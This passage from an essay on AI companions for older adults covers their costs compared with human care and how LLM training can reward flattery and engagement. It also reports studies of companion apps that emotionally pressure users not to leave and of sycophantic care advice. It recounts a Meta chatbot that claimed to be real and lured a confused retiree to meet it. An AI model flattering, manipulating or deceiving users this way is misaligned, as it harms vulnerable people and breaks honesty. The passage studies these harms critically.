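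The ratios for the two seals differ by 16 cents, or about 1%, so Mervin and colleagues say that the switched-off seal offered "marginally greater value for money". Haltaufderheide and colleagues cite the same study but call PARO "far less cost-effective" than the toy. The Queensland trial doesn't support that claim, or the stronger one in their abstract that such devices are far less *effective* than plush toys.

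Mervin and colleagues conclude that both seals are cost-effective, because estimates for group activities and sensory treatments are much higher. But $50.47 over 30 sessions is $1.68 per session, which would pay for a few minutes of a care worker's time at most. If someone has to sit with the resident for the full 15 minutes, the cost rises several times over. The homes with PARO also spent more than the homes without it, so being cost-effective did not mean saving money.

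### What ElliQ costs and who pays

ElliQ costs $59 a month, or $49 a month if paid a year in advance and $39 if paid two years in advance. There is also a starting fee of $249, so the first year on the annual plan costs $837. In 2023 the subscription was $30 a month, according to Fry.

Many users pay nothing because a public programme covers the cost. Pluribus News' *As America's population ages, states are looking to AI to fill the gaps* lists Wisconsin, Florida and New York as states that provide ElliQ to some groups, in addition to Washington, where Medicaid covers it. Fierce Healthcare reports that ElliQ's maker also has agreements with Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide Medicare coverage to many older Americans.

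The table shows what the money spent on ElliQ could buy in other services, at the rates Washington's Department of Social and Health Services (DSHS) lists in *All HCS Rates* (2025). It uses ElliQ's retail price, which may differ from what the state pays.

| Service | State rate from July 2025 | What $837 buys |
|---|---|---|
| Home care from an agency | $10.73 per quarter-hour | 19.5 hours |
| Adult day care in a metropolitan county | $71.16 a day | nearly 12 days |
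| Home-delivered meals | $8.50 each | 98 meals |

ElliQ costs about as much as 22 minutes of home care a week, or one day a month at a centre with other people. That is cheap for something available all day, but the alternatives are affordable too.

Washington officially pays for help with tasks. Washington DSHS's *Community First Choice (CFC)* (2025), a manual that predates the statewide offer, requires assistive technology to make clients more independent or to substitute for human help. It also excludes ongoing purchases and normally limits spending to $550 a year. A subscription to ElliQ would not fit those rules, and the state pays for the device under a separate code. Washington DSHS's *Roads to Community Living* describes the service as suggestions, cues and reminders for daily tasks and health, and help taking part in the community, but does not mention loneliness.

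ElliQ's reminders save money only if somebody else stops giving them. Intuition Robotics says that ElliQ reduces the strain caused by the shortage of carers, but also that it complements existing home care. If clients keep all their hours of care, the state pays for both ElliQ and the care, but if it cuts those hours, clients lose time with a person. Participants in a Washington pilot used ElliQ about 60 times a day but averaged only 275 health and wellness activities a year, or about five a week, so most of the use was apparently for something else.

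### Why the cost of isolation is not a saving

Supporters of these purchases often cite the cost of isolation. In an article on New York's purchase, HomeCare cites an AARP estimate that social isolation accounts for $6.7 billion a year in extra Medicare spending. That is how much more Medicare spends on isolated people, and AI companions would save only part of it, if any.

Some of the extra spending has causes other than isolation. A stroke, for example, may stop a man from going to his club and also put him in hospital, and finding him company would not undo the stroke. The estimate also concerns isolation, while most of the evidence for ElliQ concerns loneliness, and a device may ease loneliness without changing isolation.

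Suppose Medicare spends $1,600 a year more on an isolated woman than on a similar woman with plenty of contacts, and isolation causes half of the difference. A companion that reduced this $800 effect by a tenth would save Medicare $80 a year but cost $837 in its first year.

Even a real saving may not go to whoever bought the device. If New York's Office for the Aging buys an ElliQ that prevents a hospital stay, the federal Medicare programme saves most of the money. Insurers can also gain even if the total cost of care doesn't fall. ElliQ's *Turning trusted relationships into better health support* offers to help health organisations complete screenings and improve their results on HEDIS and CAHPS, two sets of quality measures for health plans. Medicare pays bonuses to highly rated plans, so an insurer could profit from the device while Medicare spends more.

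Delaying a move to a nursing home is the most promising source of savings because residential care is so expensive. At $100,000 a year, a place costs $274 a day, so ElliQ would cover its first-year price if it delayed admission by an average of about three days per user. An average delay that short is quite possible.

But the average includes people who would have stayed at home anyway. If one user in ten would otherwise move within the year, the device has to delay each of those moves by about a month. The delay has to be longer if the person needs paid carers at home in the meantime. No trial described so far has tested whether a talking companion delays such moves. The nearest evidence is the Florida hospital trial, which tested robotic pets.

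Some sellers compare the price of their products with the cost of care that those products can't replace. Electronic Caregiver's *As Senior Care Costs Approach $100,000 to $160,000 Annually by 2030* (2026), for example, compares those sums with about $10 a day for the company's own AI product. The higher price pays for people who wash, dress and lift residents, which a program cannot do. Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that many families increasingly find home carers and nursing homes too expensive. A device may help families who haven't hired a carer, but it doesn't reduce what they spend on care.

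### The work that companions create

The anthropologist James Wright studied a Japanese care home that was trying out PARO, the humanoid robot Pepper and a lifting robot, and found that they added to the staff's work (*Robots Won't Save Japan*, 2023). Care workers soon stopped using the lifting robot because wheeling it from room to room took too long. When Pepper led exercises, a care worker had to stand beside it and copy its movements so that residents would join in. PARO needed watching too, because one resident tried to pull off its fur and another would not eat or go to bed without it. Staff also had to clean the robots, start them up, explain them to residents and put them away.

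This was a single home, and staff might have become quicker with practice. But the national survey by Eggleston and colleagues also gives little reason to expect savings on wages, since Japanese homes that adopted robots ended up with more care workers and nurses. The extra staff may be good for residents, but they make care more expensive.

Talking devices create different work. To order an ElliQ under Roads to Community Living, a Washington case manager fills in a form on the company's website, records the service in the client's file, authorises payment and sends the client a formal notice. Someone also has to introduce the device, and the company supplies case managers with leaflets for this.

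The company tells health organisations that they can support people at scale "without adding staff, managing devices, or redesigning workflows". It also promises to alert the organisations to changes in people's mood, sleep and pain. A nurse then has to read the alerts and decide which ones need a call. Welfare workers have to do the same with recordings from Hyodol dolls. An early warning may save money by preventing a hospital stay, but the organisation has to pay for the nurse's time either way.

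Relatives and neighbours do some of the work without pay. ElliQ's app lets a daughter follow her mother's use of the device, set goals for her and receive updates. This may reassure the daughter, but the time she spends on it does not appear in any state budget. When Dorothy Elicati fell at home, ElliQ heard her and called a neighbour. The company says the device is not an emergency alert system, so a user at risk of falling still needs a separate alarm.

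### A telephone call from a person

When asked why the state does not use people instead, Olsen told Fry, "I can't snap my fingers and make somebody show up at Mrs. Jones' house." That is a good answer for home visits but not for telephone calls, because a caller can live anywhere.

Maninder Kahlon and colleagues tested such calls in *Effect of Layperson-Delivered, Empathy-Focused Program of Telephone Calls* (2021). They randomised 240 clients of a Texas meal-delivery charity, most of them aged 65 or over, to receive calls or no calls for four weeks during the pandemic. The 16 callers were 17 to 23 years old and had only brief training in empathetic conversation. They rang every day at first, and clients could then choose fewer calls, down to two a week.

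By the end of the trial, people who received calls scored 1.1 points lower on the 3–9 version of the three-item UCLA scale. The effect size was 0.48, compared with about 0.3 for the human-operated robot in Tokyo. Depression and anxiety also improved. The two trials used different participants and questionnaires, so the larger effect does not prove that a caller works better than a robot. The Texas trial also shares some of the Tokyo trial's weaknesses, since it was short and its control group knew it was getting nothing. Still, there is at least as much evidence for the calls as for any talking companion.

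The cost of calls depends mainly on who makes them. If each call takes 15 minutes including notes, two calls a week take 26 hours a year. That would cost $401 at the median care wage in Fry's article, or $1,116 at the rate Washington pays home-care agencies, which also covers overheads. ElliQ costs $837 in the first year and $588 in each later year. Two calls a week are therefore in the same price range as the device, although daily calls would cost much more.

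New York planned to place 834 ElliQs. Calling that many people for 15 minutes twice a week would take 417 hours a week, or about 21 callers working 20 hours each. A state could recruit them, perhaps from students or retired people who could not do physical care work. But the calls would fill only half an hour of each person's week, and nobody would answer at three in the morning. Some people may want both. A trial could randomise lonely people to a device, calls or both, and measure staff hours and hospital stays along with loneliness.

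### When the saving is real

Haltaufderheide and colleagues accept that the double-benefit argument could succeed for some device. If a companion used fewer resources than the alternatives, benefited its users and did not threaten their autonomy, they think there would be a *prima facie* obligation to consider using it. That obligation would give way to stronger moral reasons, such as the value of human contact or an objection to deception. Those who promise savings bear the burden of showing that they are real.

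If a companion saves money but provides worse company than a person, it does not meet these conditions, because its users lose something. The buyer then has to defend a trade-off between money and company.

Suppose a council pays for a weekly one-hour visit to each of 100 lonely people. At Washington's agency rate, this costs about $223,000 a year. The same money would pay for a first year of ElliQ for 266 people. If a visitor reduces each person's loneliness by 5 points and a device by 3, the visits reduce loneliness by 500 points in total and the devices by 798, so on that measure alone the council should switch to devices.

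But despite the total gain, each of the 100 people who had visitors would be lonelier than before, so that 166 others could have a device. Some of the 100 may have no other human company, and the objection that people need a minimum of human contact applies fully to them. The switch is easier to defend if the people who lose a visitor have other company or prefer the device. It is indefensible if the council promises to help more lonely people and then spends the money on road repairs.

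A limited budget more easily justifies offering a companion to someone on a waiting list, because she has no visitor to lose.

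## What a companion should be built to achieve

A woman on a charity's waiting list for a visitor has no visits for a companion to replace, but the companion may still do her no good. Suppose a company tunes its software so that people come back every day, reports that 90% of users are satisfied, and sells the product to a council as a remedy for loneliness. Daily return is the **objective**, the quantity that training or tuning increases. The satisfaction rate is the **metric**, the figure the company reports. The companion could score well on both without reducing loneliness, which is what the council wants.

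### How an LLM companion acquires its objectives

After an LLM has learned to continue text, developers train it on human approval. Raters compare two replies to the same message and choose the better one. From many such choices, a second program learns to score replies, usually by this rule:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

A reply that scores one point more than another should win about 73% of comparisons with it. Further training adjusts the LLM until its replies score highly.

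Raters see the reply but not what happens afterwards. Suppose a mother complains that her daughter never rings. One reply agrees that the mother deserves better, and another asks when she last rang her daughter. If raters prefer the sympathetic reply, training will favour it regardless of whether the two are speaking a month later.

This kind of training can produce sycophancy, a tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when this sacrifices the truth or the users' interests. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, cite evidence that even carefully collected ratings from professionals encourage sycophancy. They also describe how OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that had validated users' doubts and fuelled their anger.

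Product decisions can add engagement as another objective. A company may give two versions of a companion to different users and keep whichever brings more of them back. After twenty such tests, users may find the product hard to stop using, even if nobody intended that. Some developers optimise for engagement explicitly, and Knox and colleagues give the example of XiaoIce, a popular Chinese chatbot.

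Developers also write instructions that set the companion's name, manner and limits. The LLM receives them before each conversation, and the user normally never sees them. An instruction to be an affectionate friend who loves hearing from the user may lead the companion to protest when she leaves, though the developer only wanted it to be warm. Instructions are easy to change, but habits from training can weaken their effect. A companion told to encourage family calls may still agree at once when a user says she can't be bothered to call.

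### What happens when users say goodbye

Many people say goodbye to a chatbot before closing it, especially after a long conversation. A company that earns money from use wants them to continue just when they want to stop.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested six popular companion apps, using an LLM to play the user. In 200 conversations on each app, the simulated user said it was leaving after four exchanges. The researchers judged whether the app's reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay. Some replies complained that it was too soon to go, some hinted at something the user would miss, and some pretended to grab the user's arm.

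PolyBuzz did this in 59% of cases, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5% and Chai in 13.5%. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for these five. The sixth app, Flourish, never did it. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a formal social purpose. It shows that a companion can let people leave, but one app is not enough to show that the company's purpose is the reason.

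De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the pressure works by asking 1,161 American adults to chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The researchers randomly assigned the reply each person received. After a plain farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.2 messages. After "before you go, I want to say one more thing", they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. When the companion pleaded with them not to leave because it existed solely for them, they stayed for 42 seconds.

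A company that tracked only minutes would count these longer conversations as success, but the researchers found no sign that people stayed because they were enjoying themselves. Curiosity and anger partly explained why they stayed. In 75% of the 250 conversations the researchers read in which people had replied to a manipulative farewell from the companion, the person repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely.

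Companies cannot rely on annoyed customers to warn them. In another experiment, people read one of the farewells and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app, from 0 to 100. The needy plea scored 70, against 46 for a neutral reply. The line about "one more thing", which had kept people longest, scored only 43.

The participants in these experiments were in their forties on average and had just started using the companion, so older users may react differently. De Freitas suggests that older people who have lost relatives or pets could be especially vulnerable, because they have fewer chances to care for someone and a companion that feigns distress gives them one. This is a prediction rather than a finding, but the Hyodol doll makes a similar appeal when it tells a returning user that it waited all day.

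### Flattery in dementia care

Sycophancy can also affect the advice LLMs give to people who care for older adults. In *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, Kolb (2026) asked four LLMs about fake bus stops, which some care homes install so that residents who want to leave will sit and wait instead. No one with dementia took part in the study. Kolb wrote five versions of the question, ranging from a neutral request for information to a message from an experienced ward manager who wanted help to set up a fake bus stop and whose team was in favour.

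Each model answered each version five times, for a total of 100 answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked every answer for seven points, such as whether it mentioned that the bus stop deceives residents and whether it recommended honest alternatives first. The table shows average scores out of seven for three of the versions.

| Model | Neutral question | Staff member asks for a recommendation | Ward manager asks for help |
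|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 4.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.2 | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 5.0 | 1.6 |
| Mistral Large | 6.0 | 5.4 | 0.2 |

Kolb concludes that all four models are sycophantic. The scores support this less clearly than they first appear to, because they barely changed when a staff member with agitated residents asked for a recommendation. Mistral Large dropped to 3.0 on a milder version, in which a nurse had heard that the bus stops work well and asked whether that was true. But the only question on which all four models lost two points or more came from the ward manager, who asked how to install a bus stop, not whether to install one. An answer about installation will leave out some of the ethics even if it isn't sycophantic. The study also covered only one topic, and one of the four models marked the answers.

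The result still matters for residents, because managers who ask after making up their minds get fewer warnings than those who ask with an open mind. A talking companion could face the same pressure if, for example, a daughter told it that her mother is calmer indoors and asked it to discourage outings.

LLMs often give risky answers to messages that they can classify as risky. *GrandGuard* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten LLMs on 500 messages that would be risky coming from an older person, such as a question about repairing a ceiling light alone in the dark. The share of safe answers ranged from 23% for GPT-4.1-mini to 90% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the researchers asked the models to classify the messages, most models labelled at least 60% of them unsafe. The test was strict, since an answer passed only if it avoided the danger and mentioned why age made it worse. But the gap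 between the models' classifications and their answers suggests that developers need to change what training rewards as well as what information models learn.

### Tests over longer conversations

A reply can look harmless on its own and still be part of a harmful pattern. In *CompanionSafe*, Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) had ten LLMs play companions while another LLM played the user and tried to provoke behaviour such as manipulation or control. Such behaviour appeared in 9.8% of conversations with one reply and 28.1% of those with seven.

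Of the seven-reply conversations that went wrong, only 16% did so at the first reply, so a test of single replies would miss most failures. This does not show that companions get worse as they talk. If every reply had an independent 9.8% chance of going wrong, about 51% of seven-reply conversations would contain a failure (1 − 0.902⁷). Failure rates at seven replies also varied widely by model, from 5.4% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 57.9% for Qwen3-32B.

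A council cannot assume that a more capable model will make a better companion. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on real messages to ChatGPT, some of them rewritten, that had led earlier models to flatter the user, hide that they were machines or present themselves as a substitute for other people. Grok-4.7 made these mistakes in 13.8% of checks, GPT-6 Astra in 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%, although Grok-4.7 is the weakest of the three on general tests of ability. Letting a model reason for longer did not help. These rates overstate how often the mistakes occur in ordinary use, because the researchers selected messages likely to provoke them.

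Several weeks of contact are harder to test. In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated 432 relationships of 30 days each. They conclude that short tests overestimate safety, because in about half of the relationships the average safety score was lower on the last day than on the first. This is weak evidence of decline, since scores varying randomly around a steady level would give much the same result.

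Their more useful finding is that the companions scored lowest, at about 2 out of 4, on encouraging independence and on helping users connect with other people. Both scores come from simulated users aged 19 to 29, the oldest in the study, but both kinds of support are also among the things an isolated 85-year-old most needs from a companion.

A companion's warm manner may contribute to harm. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, tested Replika with simulated users who had conditions such as depression and post-traumatic stress. Its replies mostly expressed curiosity and caring, and almost never disapproval. The researchers judged 15.2% of the replies harmful, often because Replika went along with talk of self-harm or heavy drinking instead of steering away from it.

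### Relationships with no natural end

Companion software can stay in a person's life indefinitely, unlike a volunteer befriender, who may eventually move away. Knox and colleagues list this lack of an endpoint among the traits of companions that could do harm. A company that earns money from each month of use has little reason to plan for the relationship to end, and one that releases a new version every few weeks may never see how people behave after three years.

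The user then has to end the relationship alone, and may feel guilty about it. One Replika user quoted in the analysis avoided the chatbot for a day while worrying about what would happen to it if their conversations stopped. Knox and colleagues present most of these harms as hypotheses for others to test.

One proposal is a companion that becomes less demanding over time or reaches a happy ending. Some Tamagotchis, the virtual pets of the 1990s, found a partner and left home instead of dying. But for an 88-year-old widower, a departure arranged by a company could be one more loss. It would be kinder for the companion to stay available but start fewer conversations as he finds more human company. Its maker should also plan for changes in his life that could end the relationship, such as a move to a nursing home that does not allow the device.

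### One developer's stated aims

Intuition Robotics has published aims for ElliQ that have little to do with keeping people talking. *Building a companion* (Berlinger, Ackerman and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's code of ethics and its internal guidance on ElliQ's character. The code requires ElliQ to support relationships between people rather than replace them, and to limit how often it approaches the user each day. The company also promises never to use the user's relationship with ElliQ to sell anything.

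The user's own wishes are meant to guide ElliQ's recommendations. If a relative proposes a goal, such as a daily walk, the user must agree before ElliQ promotes it. Health professionals whom the user has connected can set some goals directly, including medication instructions. The documents also call for authenticity, so ElliQ must remind a confused user that it is a robot.

These are good aims, but Berlinger and colleagues studied documents rather than conversations or outcomes. Two of the seven authors work for the company, including its head, Dor Skuler. The public code gives no figure for the daily limit, and Skuler has elsewhere presented ElliQ's 45 contacts a day as an advantage. ElliQ also told Jan Worrell that it had worried about going to the wrong house, which fits poorly with a promise of honesty. The company could show that the code works by publishing how often ElliQ suggests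 calling a friend and how often the user then does.

### How each objective could go wrong

Any single number can rise without the user being better off.

| Candidate objective | How a companion could raise it without helping |
|---|---|
| Minutes of use | Promise another story whenever the user says goodnight |
| Satisfaction | Take her side in every quarrel, then ask for a rating |
| Loneliness score | Persuade her that she needs less company |
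| Human contacts | Place so many calls that her relatives dread them |
| Her own goals | Suggest goals she would have reached anyway |

The loneliness score is the best of these measures for most purposes, but a companion can narrow the gap between wanted and actual contact either by increasing the contact a person has or by reducing how much they want. If it keeps telling a widow that other people are tiring, she may come to want fewer visits, and her honest answers to the questionnaire would then produce a better score.

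Counting contacts prevents that, but a companion built to raise the count would pester people like the beekeeper, who is content with two conversations a week. Letting users choose their own goals allows for such differences. However, an LLM that helps someone choose a goal can also influence the choice, and the company would benefit if users chose "talk to my companion every day".

### Two invented companions

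Suppose researchers randomise 300 lonely people to companion A, companion B or no companion for six months. Companion A answers each goodbye with a question and agrees with its user whenever she says someone has let her down. Companion B says goodnight when its user does, mentions that bingo starts at two, and offers to ring her niece. All three groups start with an average loneliness score of 50 on the 20–80 scale and an average of eight visits a month.

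| After six months | Companion A | Companion B | No companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use per day | 95 minutes | 25 minutes | none |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 4.7 | 4.1 | not asked |
| Loneliness score | 49 | 45 | 49 |
| Visits per month | 6 | 9 | 8 |

A company that looked only at minutes and satisfaction would keep A and drop B. A's users do like it, but they are no less lonely than people without a companion, and they have lost two visits a month. B's users are 4 points less lonely than that same group and have gained a visit. The company could learn this only by counting visits and following people who had no companion.

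### A constrained objective

If a buyer combines these results into one score, a large benefit can offset a serious loss. Suppose the score adds a point for each point of loneliness relieved and subtracts a point for each monthly visit lost. Companion C relieves 8 points of loneliness, but its users lose five visits a month, so it scores 3. Companion D relieves 2 points and its users lose no visits, so it scores 2. C scores higher, even though people who used to have eight visits a month now have three.

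A constraint sets a limit that no amount of relief can buy off:

**Improve** users' loneliness and their progress towards goals they chose,

**provided that** their contact with other people does not fall and their false beliefs about the companion do not grow.

Companions A and C fail this test because their users lost visits. B and D meet the visits requirement, so the choice between them depends on loneliness and goals, as long as neither misleads its users.

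Researchers should judge both conditions against a control group, because people can lose social contacts and dementia can cause false beliefs even without a companion. They should also check how each user's contacts change, because the average would stay the same if ten people gained a visit and ten lost one. To track beliefs, they could ask users whether the companion misses them, whether it needs anything, and whether they are talking to a person.

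A small trial may find no clear fall in contact even when there is one. Researchers should therefore decide beforehand how large a fall they would tolerate, and accept the companion only if the confidence interval rules out a fall that large. This takes many participants. A trial would need roughly 500 people to detect a loss of four contacts a month and roughly 2,000 to detect a loss of two, because halving the difference quadruples the number needed.

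Developers cannot train an LLM directly on this objective, because they cannot tell from a questionnaire after six months which of 10,000 replies helped. They can train it on behaviour visible in a conversation, such as accepting the user's first goodbye, taking an interest in her friends and never claiming to have missed her. They can then use trials to decide which version to keep.

### Users who prefer the machine

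Bang Chun-ja says that she prefers her talking dolls to people. She might reasonably ask why a company should protect her contact with anyone. An adult who finds her neighbours dull may spend her evenings reading a novel, and nobody tests whether reading leaves her with fewer visits.

The constraint limits what the maker may do and leaves Bang free to see fewer people if she likes. If contact falls in a trial, researchers should ask participants why, because a woman who used her new confidence to stop seeing a bullying brother has not been harmed. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) recommends distinguishing meaningful engagement, signs of growing reliance and actual harm, so that regulators don't treat every close tie to an AI as an illness. The design rules behind EUDAIMONIA set defaults that an informed adult may override, for instance by asking the companion to play a role.

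Heavy use does not prove that someone prefers the machine, as the farewell experiments showed. Knox and colleagues give the example of a smoker who wants a cigarette now but also wants to quit. Similarly, a man may want another hour with his AI companion tonight and still wish he went to his club on Thursdays.

The companion may also have helped create the preference. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) compared AI that sought a relationship with its users to AI that avoided one. People who talked to the relationship-seeking AI became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, by 5.8 percentage points (95% interval 3.2 to 8.5).

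The fairest way to learn whether a user prefers the companion or human company is to ask her when the companion is switched off and a human visitor is actually available. If she still chooses the companion, she should be able to turn off its suggestions to ring people, but it should still end the conversation when she says goodnight.

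## Safeguards for vulnerable users

Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old former chef in Piscataway, New Jersey, died in March 2025 after setting out to visit "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot character he had met on Facebook Messenger and taken for a woman. Horwitz (2025), in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, reconstructed the events from the chat transcript and interviews with Wongbandue's family.

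Wongbandue had a stroke in 2017. By early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion, had got lost in his own neighbourhood and faced a three-month wait for a dementia screening. His first message to the chatbot Billie was the letter "T", apparently a typing error, and the chatbot began to flirt. He told it that he had had a stroke and was confused. It told him its feelings went beyond a sister's love and proposed a meeting. When he asked repeatedly whether it was real, it answered "I'm REAL", then gave him a New York address and a door code.

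His wife hid his phone and tried to distract him with errands. His son called the police, who said they could not stop him but persuaded him to carry a tracking device. He left at 8:45 pm and fell near a car park while hurrying to catch a train. His family found the messages the next day.

| Step | What might have stopped it | How that could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| A stray letter starts a flirtation | No romance unless the user asks for it | He might have asked later |
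| He overlooks the AI label | A label that stays in view | He might not connect it with the woman |
| He mentions a stroke and confusion | The software drops the role-play | His messages were often garbled |
| He asks if Billie is real | A rule against claiming to be human | He might not believe the answer |
| Billie gives him an address | A ban on inviting users to meet | He might propose a place himself |
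| He packs a suitcase | A warning to a relative he has named | He might never have named one |

Meta disclosed that Billie was AI. A notice appeared at the top of the chat until the first few messages pushed it off the screen, and the letters "AI" appeared in small type under the character's name, near a blue tick that Meta uses to mark authentic profiles. A rule against claiming to be human would have been easy to implement and would have applied just when he was in doubt. His daughter thinks an honest answer would probably have deterred him. Meta's internal standards for chatbots ran to more than 200 pages but did not restrict them from claiming to be real or inviting users to meet. Four months after his death, Billie was still doing both in chats with a Reuters reporter.

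### Who is vulnerable, and to what

A user is vulnerable to a companion when her condition and the product's behaviour together make harm likely. Wongbandue would have been in little danger from a chatbot that only discussed recipes. A sharp 90-year-old might not believe Billie but miss a subscription fee in small print because of poor eyesight. A man of 60 with no impairment may be easy to exploit in the month after his wife's funeral. Someone with dementia may recognise a claim as false in the morning and believe it in the evening.

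Age is therefore a poor guide to who needs protection. In the legal article *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise China's new AI companion rules for defining vulnerable groups by a single criterion, and recommend taking mental condition into account. But companies would then have to assess each user's mental condition, which means collecting sensitive data and sometimes misjudging users. When a safeguard places little burden on other users, as with a rule that the AI must not claim to be human, it is simpler to apply it to everyone.

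### Disclosure

New York requires operators to tell users that they are not communicating with a human. Bores, a New York lawmaker, says in BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors* (2025) that people who know they are talking to AI begin to treat it as human, and that a reminder interrupts their growing attachment. A user with dementia may instead need the reminder because she has forgotten that she is talking to AI.

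The New York State Senate's *Section 1702 Notifications* (2025) requires a notice at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the interaction continues. A woman who remembers the notice for only ten minutes could spend the next 170 without knowing what she is talking to. If her chats are short, she may hear only one notice, in the morning, however many chats she has that day. Wongbandue's entire correspondence with Billie, for instance, came to about a thousand words.

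More frequent notices would not necessarily be better. A woman with dementia who is told twenty times a day that her friend is a machine may be hurt each time, or may not believe it. A companion for people with dementia should therefore also answer truthfully whenever its user asks what it is, and never claim to have a body, a home or a human life.

Some companies still fail to ensure that their chatbots admit to being AI. For an article by Phillips in *The Ticker Tape*, a legal scholar asked several companion chatbots in November 2026 whether they were human. One character on Character.ai replied, "Yes, I am." The company had told Reuters that it prominently informs users that its characters are not real people, but a notice beside the chat does little good if the character contradicts it. An adult who chooses to talk to an imitation Oscar Wilde may want him to stay in character. Software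 cannot reliably tell that adult from someone who sincerely wants to know whether the character is human, so a care provider should turn such role-play off.

### Consent and the role of relatives

Capacity to consent is the ability to understand a particular decision, weigh it and communicate a choice. It varies from one decision to another and from day to day. A woman may be able to decide whether she wants a talking lamp in her bedroom but unable to understand where its recordings go.

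Staff should get the user's consent on delivery day and ask for it again after a few weeks, after a hospital stay and after any major change to the product. They should ask at a time of day when she is usually clear-headed, and they can have her explain in her own words what the device does. If she unplugs it or turns it to face the wall, they should treat that as a refusal, even if she signed a consent form. Anyone who wants her consent to being deceived should ask for it in a separate conversation.

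A relative can help explain the device and describe what the user used to want. But a daughter who lives far away may want the device for her own peace of mind, and she cannot consent for her mother unless she has legal authority. As a reasonable default, the daughter should receive only the safety alerts her mother has agreed to, not the conversations. She may ask for the device to be removed but may not overrule her mother's refusal. This arrangement fails if there is no relative, or if the relative is taking the user's money. In those cases, a case manager with no stake in the purchase should take the relative's role.

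### Crises and handing over to a person

New York and California both require a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including a referral to a crisis service. Such a protocol would not have helped Wongbandue, who was looking forward to his trip. Older adults also face emergencies such as falls, double doses of medicine and leaving the house at night. A person with dementia may not manage to dial a hotline number after hearing it.

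China's rules on companion services come closer to what such users need. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the full text, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers must ask users for details such as their age and a guardian or emergency contact. If a user clearly faces a threat to life or health, or is suffering a serious financial loss, the provider must intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact.

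Any such system will produce false alarms. Suppose a council gives companions to 1,000 people, two of whom have a real emergency on a given day. If the software detects both but also raises an alarm for 2% of the other 998, staff receive about 22 alerts, of which only one in 11 is genuine, and may start to ignore them. The software could first ask the user a simple question, then ring a named contact, and try a second contact if the first doesn't answer. Developers have built some of this for young people. OpenAI says trained reviewers may help decide whether to notify a teenager's linked parents in cases of acute distress, according to Just Security's *China’s First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

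### Selling, fraud and personal data

Wongbandue's wife thought a fraudster was luring him to New York to rob him. A companion could help protect users from such fraud by noticing when a user talks about sending gift cards to a new friend and suggesting that she ring her son first. But it has only her account, and may cast doubt on a genuine request from a grandson who needs rent money. It should leave the decision to people and not try to block the payment.

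The companion's maker can also exploit a user. California's SB 1119, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, requires reasonable measures to stop chatbots from asking children for gifts or purchases as a condition of continuing the relationship. California's companion laws have no such rule for adults. A public buyer's contract can go further and forbid all selling during conversations.

The Chinese rules bar providers from sharing conversations with third parties unless the law provides for it or the user clearly agrees. Users can copy or delete their records, and a company needs separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information. These rules mostly concern what users have said. In *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready*, Chesterman (2026) argues that chatbots also require rules on what companies infer about users. For example, software might conclude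 from a woman's pauses and repeated questions that her memory is failing, although she never mentioned it. Deleting the recordings would not delete that conclusion, and an insurer might well pay for it.

### When the service ends or changes

In July 2026 the Chinese apps Doubao and Qwen closed the services that let users create their own AI characters. Just Security reports that users had ten days' notice, and that some were mourning characters they had modelled on dead relatives or partners. The closures coincided with the start of the rules, which forbid companies to induce emotional dependence. The rules were meant to protect attached users, but they led some of them to lose their characters abruptly.

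The rules require advance notice when a service ends but do not say how much. Even a year's notice may not help a user who forgets it, because to her the device stops answering without warning. Someone she knows should be there to explain, more than once if necessary, and to help her fill the hours she spent with it. An update can be almost as disturbing if it changes the companion's voice or erases her husband's name from its memory.

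### What the law gives adults

These are the main rules that apply to companions for adults in late 2026.

| Law | Start date | Main duties towards adults |
|---|---|---|
| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | Notice that it is not human; suicide and self-harm protocol |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled; suicide and self-harm protocol |
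| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | No harmful exploitation of vulnerability due to age or disability |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | Notice that it is AI, unless this is obvious |
| China's interim measures | 15 July 2026 | No inducing dependence; easy exit; emergency contact; reminder every two hours |

The New York State Senate's *Section 1700 Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system that remembers earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. ElliQ and Meela probably qualify, while a robot seal does not. The attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for violations, according to AGORA's *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (2025). The law does not forbid a companion from telling an adult that it is human, as long as the required notices appear. Even if the law had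 been in force, it would not have covered Wongbandue, because he used the chatbot in New Jersey.

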